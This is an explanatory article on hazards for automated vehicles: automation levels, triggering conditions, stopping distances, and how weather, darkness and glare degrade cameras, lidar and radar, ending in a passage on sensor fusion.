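# Environmental and road-user hazards for autonomous vehicles: weather, occlusion, unpredictable pedestrians and erratic drivers

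## What makes a driving scene hazardous for an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of the driving. In 2026, some of these vehicles carry passengers through San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, while many private cars steer and brake themselves but need their owners to watch the road. How well these vehicles drive depends on the conditions. Some hazards come from the environment, such as fog, ice, darkness, a closed lane or a parked truck that blocks the view. The rest come from other people on the road who step out without looking, cut in or run red lights.

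These difficulties often occur together, and the combination can be dangerous even when any one of them alone might have passed without incident. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street after dark, in rain. A child walks out from behind a parked delivery van 15 metres ahead, just as an oncoming car crosses the centre line to get round a cyclist. Raindrops cover parts of the camera lens, and headlights glare off the wet road. The van has hidden the child until now, the oncoming car has taken the space into which the driverless car might have swerved, and the wet surface lengthens the braking distance. A human driver would find this hard too.

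### The driving loop

An automated vehicle drives by repeating a cycle of four stages many times a second. It senses the scene around it, predicts how other road users will move, plans a path and a speed, and then controls the steering, motor and brakes to follow the plan. (Some developers train a single neural network to do most of this at once, but the four stages are still a useful way to locate a failure.)

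Automated vehicles sense their surroundings mostly with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record images that software uses to recognise people, signs, signals and lane markings, but they depend on light, and a single camera does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and it works in the dark. Radar measures distance and speed with reflected radio waves, which get through fog and rain much better than light does, but it gives a coarser picture of an object's shape. Sensor fusion combines the readings into one estimate of the scene. Weather, darkness and glare affect sensing, as does a parked van, because none of these sensors can reliably detect what is behind it.

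Prediction extends the estimate a few seconds into the future. The child's path depends on whether she has noticed the car, and the oncoming driver's path depends on how soon he means to pull back in. No sensor measures either. People who break traffic rules are especially hard to predict, because the rules are a large part of what makes traffic predictable.

A planner can fail even when the vehicle correctly predicts how other road users will move. It may have no safe option, as when an oncoming car blocks the only escape route, or the scene may contradict its map and traffic rules, as when a police officer waves cars through a red light. The last stage, control, relies on the tyres to deliver the force the plan requires, which they may be unable to do on ice.

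An error early in the loop carries through to the later stages. If the sensors miss the child, there is no path to predict, the planner treats the lane as empty, and working brakes receive no command. The next cycle may correct the mistake, but at 50 km/h the vehicle travels 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second of delay.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Whether a person is supposed to catch such an error depends on the kind of system. The usual classification is SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the work of a standards body for vehicle engineers, which sets out six levels. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, condenses them into a table of who does what. In plainer words it runs:

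| Level | Name | What the system does | What the human does | Where and when it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No sustained driving | Drives throughout | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Shares steering and speed control with the driver | Watches the road and does the rest of the driving | Within set limits |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in when needed | Within set limits |
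| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Steers, controls speed and watches the road | Stays ready to take over if the system cannot go on | Within set limits |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving and copes by itself if it cannot go on | Need not take over | Within set limits |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The same as at Level 4 | Need not take over | Without set limits |

For hazards, the most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Levels of Automation*, from the American carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives traffic jam assist as a Level 2 example, in which the car keeps its lane and distance in a motorway queue while the driver monitors everything. SAE calls only Level 1 "driver assistance", but the term is commonly used for Level 2 as well. From Level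 3 upwards, SAE uses the term "automated driving system" for a system that does the whole driving task while it is engaged.

An SAE level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can drive at Level 2 on one road and at Level 3 on the next. SAE assigns the roles of driver and system according to the feature's design, regardless of how people behave. A driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver, though a negligent one. The level matters when explaining a crash. A Level 2 design allows for the system missing a child, because it relies on the driver to brake, whereas a Level 4 system has no such backup inside the car.

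When a Level 4 system detects that it cannot continue, it has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over and stopping. SAE excludes automatic emergency braking from its levels because it intervenes briefly instead of driving on a sustained basis.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which cover the higher levels of automation, in June 2026. The rules require such a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and must keep monitoring the vehicles after sale.

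### Operating limits

Every level of driving automation from 1 to 4 has an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which a system is approved to drive. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, repeats SAE's definition, which includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. ISO also includes the state of the system, such as the vehicle's speed and what its sensors can perceive.

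The simplest defence against a hazard is to set limits that keep the car off the road in dangerous conditions, but this works only if a person or software recognises in time that a limit is near. Two suspensions of Waymo's driverless taxi service in November 2026 show why timing matters. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) dates the first to Wednesday 18 November, during heavy rain. By then, several cars had already met flooded streets they could not get through and had caused traffic jams, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Five days later, the company acted on the forecast. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) describes a pause from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, ahead of storms and the year's highest tides.

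A regulator can narrow the limits too. ABC News also reports that earlier that month, California temporarily barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a series of incidents.

### Triggering conditions

Carmakers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for faults in electronic systems, such as a broken wire or a software bug. It does not cover hazards like rain or a van that blocks the view, where a driverless car may hit a child even though every component is working exactly as its maker specified. ISO wrote a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, which covers what it calls the safety of the intended functionality. *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) connects the concern with the vehicles' growing complexity and increasing use of artificial intelligence algorithms.

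The central idea is the triggering condition, a circumstance that causes a system to fail even though nothing in it is broken. In an example from ISO, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake. It acts on an existing weakness in the system, which the standard calls a functional insufficiency. Some of these weaknesses are gaps in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. Others are performance limits, such as a sensor with too short a range.

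Applied to the street scene, the chain of causes runs like this:

1. Darkness and drops on the lens (the triggering condition) meet a camera system that detects pedestrians poorly in such images (the insufficiency).
2. The camera system reports no pedestrian.
3. The planner holds its speed, which is the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole.
4. Harm follows if the child is in the lane and nobody brings the car under control in time.

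In the second step, lidar or radar might still detect the child. The camera's weakness would then be what ISO calls a multiple-point insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere. This is the main safety argument for carrying several kinds of sensor. The argument is weaker when one circumstance keeps all of them from detecting a hazard, as the van does.

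In the ISO standard, a hazard is a potential source of harm that the vehicle's own behaviour creates, and fog is at most a trigger for it. Most people, and most of the research literature, would call the fog or the van the hazard. That usage is harmless enough as long as readers remember that the danger from fog depends on the particular system. Fog that blinds one car's lidar may leave another car's radar with a usable view.

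Triggering conditions can lie inside or outside a system's operating limits. Switching a system on where its manual forbids it is a foreseeable misuse, which ISO treats as a potential trigger in its own right. Conditions inside the limits are more troublesome, because the manufacturer has promised that the system can cope with them. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case* (2023) therefore uses the categories in descriptions of the operating limits to build a list of candidate triggers. *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles* turns potential triggers, such as a hidden traffic sign, into simulated tests.

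### Sorting the hazards

Much of the survey literature on hazardous scenes goes back to *Is it Safe to Drive?* (2018). In it, Guo, Kurup and Shah asked what makes a scene more or less "driveable" for an autonomous car, because cars at different levels of automation can respond to a hard scene in different ways. A car at Level 2 or 3 that recognises a scene as too hard can hand over to its driver. A car at Level 4 or 5 has no such fallback, so it needs a more detailed description of the hazard to slow down, stop or analyse the scene further. The survey catalogues public driving datasets, reviews risk scores and sets out twelve factors in two groups.

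Eight of the factors are explicit, meaning that a vehicle can perceive them directly:

- weather and visibility
- illumination, including dusk, shade and night
- road geometry, with intersections and roundabouts harder than straight highway
- road condition, such as damage and rough surfaces
- road construction, with its altered layout and its workers
- lane markings that are broken, missing or irregular
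- traffic condition, such as heavy flow or very high speeds
- static and dynamic objects, from pedestrians to lost cargo

The other four are implicit: the behaviour of other vehicles, pedestrians, motorcyclists and bicyclists, and the driver inside the automated car, who may be distracted or drowsy when asked to take over. The automated vehicle has to infer these from what it observes. A camera can show that a man is standing at the kerb facing the road, but the vehicle has to guess whether he intends to cross.

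The division matches the driving loop fairly well, since explicit factors mainly test sensing and implicit ones prediction, but some hazards don't fit neatly. The van in the street scene is an explicit factor, yet the car can't see the child behind it or observe any behaviour from which to infer her presence. The car can see that a road is wet, but it must estimate how hard its tyres can brake there. ISO describes the scene that any vehicle or human driver perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth", and on that view even the explicit factors are partly inferred.

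Guo and colleagues also warned that the factors interact. Weather and road layout change how people drive and walk, but most of the behaviour studies they reviewed covered only one type of road user.

Engineers who design tests often describe a scene in layers instead: the road's geometry, the traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to both, objects, and the environment. A later version adds digital information as a sixth layer, and PEGASUS, a German research project, used six layers to describe operating limits. The layers make it easy to build a test by changing one thing and keeping the rest constant, but they describe what is in a scene, not whether any of it is dangerous.

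*Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) derives its classification of hazards from crashes. The researchers drafted it from a public database that held 588 records at the end of 2022, then tested it on 117 further collision reports from California. The taxonomy first separates the vehicle from its surroundings, and has three categories and 15 classes in total. It includes worn parts, failed sensors and security threats, which the 2018 survey left out. However, the early sample of crash reports clustered around a few causes, so the researchers had to add cases from news headlines and their own experience to cover rarer events. Test fleets also tend to stay within their operating limits, so their crash records probably contain little about heavy snow or dense fog.

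More recent work devotes less space to the hazards themselves. *Risk assessment in autonomous driving* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2025) covers the sources of risk as one topic alongside assessment methods and the data and system architecture that assessment requires.

### Distance and time

However a hazard arises, the vehicle needs enough road to respond to it. The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = v \cdot t + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

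where $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the delay between the hazard coming into view and the brakes taking hold, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient (the ratio of the greatest braking force to the vehicle's weight) and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the road the car covers before it starts to slow. The second comes from setting the car's energy of motion, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, equal to the work the brakes do over the distance, $\mu m g$ times that distance; the mass $m$ cancels. The formula assumes a level road and full braking throughout.

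A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a delay of 0.5 s covers 6.9 m before it starts braking. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, reasonable for dry asphalt, it needs another 12.3 m to stop, or about 19 m in all. The child in the street scene appeared at 15 m, so the car would reach her at about 29 km/h even on a dry road. If the rain had halved the friction coefficient to 0.4, the stopping distance would be about 32 m and the car would reach her at about 41 km/h.

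Each hazard affects a different part of the formula. Poor visibility and slow recognition lengthen $t$, a slippery surface lowers $\mu$, and a parked van shortens the distance available for stopping. Speed is the one quantity the vehicle can always choose, and the braking term grows with its square. To stop within 15 m on the wet street, the car would have had to pass the van at no more than about 33 km/h.

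The corresponding measure in time is time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 m behind another and gaining on it at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 6 seconds. At 50 km/h, the 19 m stopping distance corresponds to a time to collision of about 1.4 seconds with a stationary obstacle straight ahead. A car that detects the obstacle any later than that cannot avoid it by braking alone.

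The measure is popular largely because it is easy to compute, but Guo and colleagues point out that most calculations of it rely on simple assumptions about how vehicles move. The basic version assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and course. An oncoming driver who is about to swerve across the line may therefore register as no threat until the swerve begins, and the vehicle cannot measure the gap to a child still hidden behind a van.

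## How fog, rain, snow, darkness and glare degrade sensors

Bad weather and poor light shorten the distance at which a vehicle detects an obstacle, leaving it less room to stop. Fog droplets, raindrops and snowflakes weaken the light or radio waves travelling between a sensor and an object. They also reflect some of that energy, so a lidar or radar may detect an object where there is only water. Water, ice and dirt can also settle on the sensor's window. Darkness and glare mainly affect cameras.

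Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, scored these effects from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detections or no detection). A score of 3 means errors up to 30% of the time.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain (under 4 mm/h) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm/h) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
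| Dense smoke or mist (visibility under 100 m) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Snow | 2 falling, 3 lying | 5 | 2 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt or water on the sensor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The scores are judgements based on a pool of studies that used different equipment, and the table has no row for ordinary darkness. The scores are a fair starting point, but some of the measurements below don't match them, especially for radar.

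### How fog weakens light

Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that is left. After a distance $d$, a beam that started with intensity $I_0$ has

$$I = I_0\, e^{-\alpha d}$$

where $\alpha$ is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which the fog removes light per metre travelled. Fog does this mostly by scattering light out of the beam and absorbs very little of it.

A camera suffers twice, because fog also scatters daylight into the lens. The brightness it records for an object at distance $d$ is

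$$I = J e^{-\alpha d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\alpha d})$$

where $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air and $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself. As $d$ grows, the first term fades and everything approaches the same grey. The contrast between an object and the fog behind it shrinks by the factor $e^{-\alpha d}$.

Visibility, $V$, is usually defined as the distance at which contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value. Setting $e^{-\alpha V} = 0.05$ gives $\alpha = \ln(20)/V$, or roughly $3/V$. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, $\alpha$ is about 0.06 per metre. At 50 m, a camera gets $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of the clear-air contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its return is $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25%, of the clear-air value.

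More laser power extends a lidar's range in fog only slightly. In clear air, the return from a large surface falls with the square of the distance. If a lidar can just detect such a surface at 150 m, in fog with $\alpha = 0.06$ it gets an equally strong return from only 28 m. Doubling the laser's power would extend the clear-air range to 212 m, but the range in fog to just 32 m, which is about the distance a car at 50 km/h needed to stop on the wet street in the earlier example.

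*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) applied the same laws to about 660 simulated driving scenes, half of them at night. At a visibility of 50 m, the simulated lidar returned essentially nothing from beyond about 36 m.

### Cameras in fog and rain

Panwar and colleagues also measured how the loss of contrast affects software that detects vehicles in camera images. They trained a detector on clear images and ran it on the same scenes with fog added. Its accuracy score, which combines missed vehicles with false detections, fell by 19% at a visibility of 165 m and by 61% at 50 m. The detector found 62% of the labelled vehicles in clear air and 25% in the densest fog. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the labels covered vehicles up to 100 m away. Training on foggy images recovered most of the loss, so part of it came from the lack of fog in the original training images.

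Tests with real water are smaller and usually indoors. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, drove an Audi towards a fixed camera, lidar and radar in a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, starting 20 m away. They repeated the approach in dry air, in fog with a visibility of about 8 m, and in artificial rain of 16 mm/h (heavy) and 98 mm/h (a cloudburst), with the lights on and in darkness. In fog with the lights on, the detection software's confidence score for the car reached its dry-air level only when the car was close, while rain made much less difference.

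Simple measures of image quality can be misleading in fog. In the hall, contrast averaged over the whole picture was highest in daytime fog, because the bright fog spread the pixel values over a wider range, even though the car was harder to find.

Rain degrades camera images far more when it lands on the lens. A drop there bends light from other parts of the scene and appears as a large blur because it is so close to the camera. Researchers in Linz, Austria, recorded a pedestrian with an exposed camera on a research car and ran a small detection network on the video. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports that the network found the pedestrian in every frame in dry weather but in only 8.3% of frames in rain. Blowing a jet of air across the lens raised this to 41.6%, but the network still missed the pedestrian in most frames. The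 test used only 100 seconds of video for each condition, and the paper does not state the rain rate.

The blower and its tubing cost less than €100 and can serve several cameras. The other options all have drawbacks. Water-repellent lenses help only partly, and sprays wear off. Ultrasonic cleaners, which vibrate the lens to shake drops off, cost more than €100 per camera. The heated housings used by film crews work well but can cost several thousand euros. A camera behind the windscreen can share the wipers, but cameras on the roof or sides cannot. Zhang and colleagues point out that snowflakes can also melt on the lens and then refreeze into an opaque layer.

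Thermal cameras, which record the heat people and objects give off, tolerate drops much better. In *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), a thermal camera kept 90% of its response despite a large drop about 6 mm across. The drop acted roughly like a small opaque patch on the lens, slightly dimming the picture.

Developers can also test with simulated lens blockages instead of waiting for rain. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) adds four kinds of artificial lens obstruction to nuScenes, a widely used set of road recordings, and degrades the lidar and radar data in controlled ways.

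### Cameras in the dark and facing the sun

At night a camera collects little light, which makes its images noisy in a way that software cannot fully correct. Because photons arrive at random, the count at a pixel that collects $N$ of them on average fluctuates by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the relative noise is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100, which is enough to hide a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge. Raising the camera's sensitivity setting amplifies the noise along with the signal. Headlights help mostly at short range, because a pedestrian at 60 m receives about a quarter of the light that reaches one at 30 m.

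A camera can collect more light by keeping the shutter open longer, but this increases motion blur. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a collection of driving videos for testing cameras, typically used an exposure of 1/40 of a second and a sensitivity of ISO 1600 at night. A car at 50 km/h moves 35 cm in that time. In an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers 100 degrees, the edge of a parked van 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side would blur across about six pixels. A pedestrian crossing 15 m ahead at walking pace would blur across only one or two from their own movement. For people straight ahead, noise and underexposure are probably larger problems than blur. Night images also have weaker colour, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025).

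In the Ingolstadt hall, darkness impaired the camera more than rain did. The detection software often missed the Audi altogether, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The night images were also the blurriest, possibly because the camera had lengthened its exposure. The test was harsher than most night driving in one respect, because the Audi had its own lights on but nothing shone towards it, whereas an automated car would have had headlights. Zhang and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which a camera system working on simulated scenes missed up to 40% more objects at night or in fog.

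It is hard to tell how much of the drop in performance at night on real roads comes from darkness itself, because traffic and pedestrians also change after dark. *DarkDriving* (2026) avoids this problem with 9,538 pairs of images, each showing the same view by day and by night, taken at a closed 69-acre test ground. Researchers can use the pairs to test object detection and methods of brightening dark images.

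Glare can exceed a camera's dynamic range, the span between the darkest and brightest details it can record in one exposure. Each pixel can hold only a limited charge, and once it is full, anything brighter comes out as the same white. With a low sun ahead, an exposure short enough to keep the sky from saturating may leave a pedestrian in the shade almost black. A longer exposure shows the pedestrian but washes out the area around the sun, which may include a traffic light. Tunnel entrances and exits cause the same problem, as do oncoming headlights at night.

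Some of the sunlight also scatters inside the lens or off dirt on the windscreen, which brightens the image and lowers its contrast much as fog does. If a pedestrian is half as bright as the road behind them, the contrast is 50%. If scattered light then adds nine times the road's original brightness to both, the difference between them stays the same, but the road appears ten times as bright, so the contrast drops to 5%.

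In the strongest light test that Zhang and colleagues describe, a 6,000-watt lamp reduced the camera's visibility almost to zero. The lamp produced 200,000 lux, roughly twice the level of direct midday sun. The lidar did better, but its output still had a large blank area around the lamp. Cameras with a high dynamic range, which can combine exposures of different lengths, largely cope with tunnels and improve driving into the sun, but they help less with reflections. In sunlight, the windscreen can reflect the dashboard, and a shop window can reflect a building. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, so it can't use such a measurement to recognise these images as false.

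There are far fewer measurements of glare than of fog. The lamp test shows an extreme case but does not give detection rates for the sun at different heights above the road. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey that marks which datasets include glare and wet-road reflections, finds that difficult conditions are covered unevenly. It also warns that many models that do well in ordinary conditions fail disproportionately when the lighting changes or surfaces are reflective.

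Infrared cameras partly avoid the problem of darkness. *Impact of Critical Situations on Autonomous Vehicles and Strategies for Improvement* (Beigi and Park, 2025) recommends them for detecting people and animals in the dark, and describes them as effective in fog, snow and rain too. Zhang and colleagues rated thermal cameras less favorably, giving them a 3 for heavy rain and dense mist and a 4 for strong light.

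### Lidar in fog, rain, snow and dust

Fog interferes with lidar mainly because droplets close to the sensor also reflect light back to it. For each pulse, the sensor records how much light returns over time and picks out the peaks. Most lidars pass on only the two or three strongest peaks. Fog between the lidar and a car may produce stronger echoes than the car does, in which case the sensor discards the car's echo before the data reaches any detection software.

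Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often this happens. They placed one to three vehicles 10–20 m from an experimental lidar in a car park, filled the gap with machine-made fog, and recorded the complete light signal in 7,527 frames. When the fog cut the vehicles' echoes to less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the true echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the beams aimed at a vehicle, compared with 65.8% when the echoes kept 40–70% of their strength. By the attenuation law, evenly spread fog with a visibility of about 100 m, which is not unusual on a foggy road, would weaken the echo from a car 15 m away to 40%. However, the machine's fog was patchy and lay directly in front of the cars, so natural fog of that density may produce less backscatter.

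Zhang and colleagues report older results on how well a lidar detected a person in a Japanese fog chamber. At a visibility of 17 m, it detected the person 13 m away, but with very few points from which to recognise a human shape. In lighter fog, with a visibility of 162 m, it detected the person 47 m away. According to the attenuation law, the returns were about 1% as strong as in clear air in the first case and 18% as strong in the second.

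Sezgin and colleagues counted about 14,000 lidar points on the floor of their hall in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. In the fog, many pulses never reached the floor, and droplets around the sensor produced a ring of false points. The loss in rain came partly from puddles. Dry asphalt scatters laser light in all directions, including back to the sensor, but a smooth film of water reflects most of it away like a mirror. A wet road can therefore leave gaps in the lidar data even after the rain has stopped.

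Raindrops on the lidar's window weaken the signal further. In calculations that Zhang and colleagues cite, small drops removed up to about half of the light, and drops half as wide as the sensor's opening removed about a quarter. Dry dirt can be worse, and a nearly even layer of dust on the window cut one scanner's maximum range by 75%. The effect of airborne dust is harder to measure because few researchers have tested road vehicles in sandstorms.

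Snowflakes are large enough to give separate false returns, but these tend to be faint. In *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025), most had intensity values between 0 and 2, at the bottom of the scale, so a simple threshold removed the majority. Snow thrown up by cars causes more trouble. In tests in Finland and Sweden, snow swirling behind a leading vehicle and behind the test car left empty areas in the lidar's view ahead and behind. Cold can also affect the sensor itself. The timing of one lidar shifted by about 6.8 nanoseconds between −20°C and +60°C, which corresponds to an error of about a metre.

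It is not fully clear how much falling snow harms detection on real roads. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five car detectors on winter recordings from Michigan and Canada, and all five became more accurate as the snowfall got heavier. Snowflakes made up 9% of the lidar points on average in the Michigan recordings and 28% in the worst frames. The Canadian recordings had somewhat less snow.

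When Yang and Bos deleted the snowflakes from the Michigan data, accuracy rose by an average of 6.7%, so the falling snow had been reducing it. But the cars in the heavy-snow frames happened to return more lidar points each, which more than made up for the loss. Yang and Bos suggest, but have not tested, that settled snow makes cars bigger and their shiny surfaces duller, which would send more light back. Deleting the flakes from the Canadian recordings made almost no difference. An earlier estimate that heavy snow can cut vehicle detection by up to 50% came from pooled recordings from several lidar models, so it may not separate the effect of the weather from that of the equipment. Comparisons of snowy and less snowy drives are weak evidence of snow's effect unless they also account for what was on the road.

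### Is radar unaffected by weather?

Radar has the best reputation of the three sensors. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review of newer radars that also measure height, describes them as strongly robust in rain and snow. Most car radars work at around 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. Fog droplets measure 1–40 thousandths of a millimetre, far too small to disturb these waves much. Darkness and glare don't affect radar. Dry dust and smoke in the air have little effect, according to the Bosch-led study *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024).

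Raindrops can weaken a radar signal because they can be millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength. Engineers measure this loss in decibels (dB). A 3 dB loss halves the power, and a 10 dB loss cuts it to a tenth. Zhang and colleagues put the loss for a 77 GHz radar at about 10 dB per kilometre in rain of 25 mm/h. Over the round trip to a car 50 m away, this is 1 dB, which leaves about 80% of the signal. The fog in the worked example weakens a lidar signal by 26 dB over the same path.

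Rain in the air weakens radar and lidar signals by similar amounts. For *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues placed a pedestrian dummy 3–44 m from both sensors in the Ingolstadt hall, in rain of up to 98 mm/h and in fog with visibilities of 20 m and 6 m. Fog affected the lidar far more than the radar. For rain at 98 mm/h, the standard formulas they used give losses of about 30 dB per kilometre for radar and 23 for lidar. Zhang and colleagues quote 35 dB per kilometre for lidar, but that figure is for visibility below 500 m and describes fog better than rain. Lidar still does worse than radar in rain overall, mainly because of false returns, wet surfaces and drops on its window.

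Rain also creates clutter, or unwanted echoes. Sezgin and colleagues' radar detected raindrops out to about 5 m in the lighter rain and 11 m in the heavier. It still registered many points on the Audi in every condition, though the fewest in heavy rain, but a car less than 20 m away is an easy target. In simulations that Zhang and colleagues discuss, echoes from heavy rain interfered more when the target reflected weakly, as a pedestrian does.

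On the road, radar can far outperform cameras in bad weather. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compares systems that describe a traffic scene from camera or radar data, using a score of 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented objects. The camera system scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while the radar systems stayed above 0.44 in all weather, though 0.44 is not a high score. Neither fog nor light snow appeared in the main training data, so the camera system's low scores may reflect unfamiliar images as well as lost information.

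Part of the reason is that radar gives a coarse picture even on a clear day. The angle of an antenna's narrowest beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a 4 mm wave and a 10 cm antenna, the beam is about 2 m wide at a distance of 50 m, so a pedestrian beside a parked car may merge with it. The Michigan lidar took a reading about every 15 cm at that distance. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists further weaknesses. Radar directly measures only movement towards or away from the sensor, so someone walking straight across its view shows almost no speed. Its waves can also bounce off several surfaces and make objects appear where there are none. The review describes radar as often more resilient than cameras or lidar in bad weather, but "not immune to precipitation".

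The most serious exception is water on the radar's cover. Arage, Kuehnle and Jakoby (2006), in *Measurement of wet antenna effects on millimetre wave propagation*, identified a film of water there as the main cause of weak radar performance in rain and snow. Researchers at Halmstad University and Volvo Cars have since measured the losses by spreading water and standard test dust on a plastic plate. *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (2025) gives these results for one passage through the plate:

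| Layer on the plate | Signal loss |
|---|---|
| Dry dust | up to 3 dB |
| Wet mud | about 10 to over 20 dB |
| Water, where thickest | over 20 dB |

The signal passes through the cover twice, and the echo from an object weakens with the fourth power of its distance. A one-way loss of 6 dB, or 12 dB in all, reduces the returning power to about a sixteenth, which halves the detection range because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A one-way loss of 20 dB would cut the range to a tenth, so a radar that normally detected a car at 150 m would do so at 15 m. Zhang and colleagues' score of 2 for dirt or water on a radar looks too low for such a loss. The test plate lay flat, though, which let the water collect. Much of it would run off an upright bumper, although damp dirt is more likely to stick.

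Snow on a radar's cover affects the sensor mainly through the liquid water it contains. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that a layer of ice had no effect on the sensor, but water could distort the beam. A dry, frozen crust that would completely block a camera's view may therefore have little effect on a radar, though the same snow can interfere with the radar as it thaws. A heated cover will melt the snow, but the signal recovers only once the water drains away.

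## Driving in poor visibility and detecting when the sensors can no longer see

Developers have four main ways to keep a vehicle safe when visibility is poor for its sensors: combining sensors that fail in different conditions, cleaning up the data, training the software on bad weather, and having the vehicle detect when its view is too poor to drive by, so that it can slow down, hand over to a driver or stop. The last matters most because the other three have limits, and a vehicle that passes those limits without detecting it keeps driving as if the road were empty.

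### Combining sensors

The simplest kind of sensor fusion is a weighted average. If two sensors report distances $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the same object, with typical errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best combined estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

so the more precise sensor counts for more. Suppose a lidar has a typical error of 0.1 m and a radar 0.5 m. In clear air the lidar rightly dominates. Now suppose that in fog the radar reports a car at 40 m while the lidar picks up an echo from droplets at 12 m. With the clear-air weights, the formula puts the object at 13 m, where there is nothing. If the software knows that the fog has raised the lidar's error to 10 m, the answer is 39.9 m. Real systems first check whether two readings could come from the same object, and they would reject this pair. They would still have to decide which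 sensor to believe.

Modern systems train a neural network to set the weights. An influential early example is *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), by Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, who recorded over 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a gated infrared camera. (A gated camera emits a flash and opens its shutter after a short delay, which keeps out light reflected by nearby fog.) The recordings contained too little extreme weather to train on, so the team trained the network on clear-weather data and tested it in fog and snow. To make this work, they had the network measure the entropy of each part of each sensor's data, which is roughly how much the readings vary there. A patch that fog has turned uniformly grey has low entropy, and the network gives it less weight.

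K-Radar (2022), a South Korean dataset, made radar a much larger part of this research. It pairs camera and lidar recordings from real fog, rain, sleet and snow with the full signal of a radar that also measures height. Researchers still use it to test how well systems combine data from these sensors in bad weather.

Radar is a poor substitute for lidar on a clear day. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in simulations where nearby cars share their sensor data. They replaced lidar with radar in one existing detection system and added radar to the lidar in another. Because radar returns are sparse, they combined several successive frames, shifting each moving point along the line of sight by its measured speed times the time elapsed. Some versions also gave extra weight to places where the radar detected movement.

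The scores below are average precision, which is lower when a detector misses vehicles or reports ones that are not there. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least the stated share.

| System, in clear weather | 50% overlap | 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and cameras | 83.7 | 63.3 |
| Radar and cameras | 75.6 | 55.8 |
| Radar and cameras, extra weight on movement | 78.0 | 58.8 |
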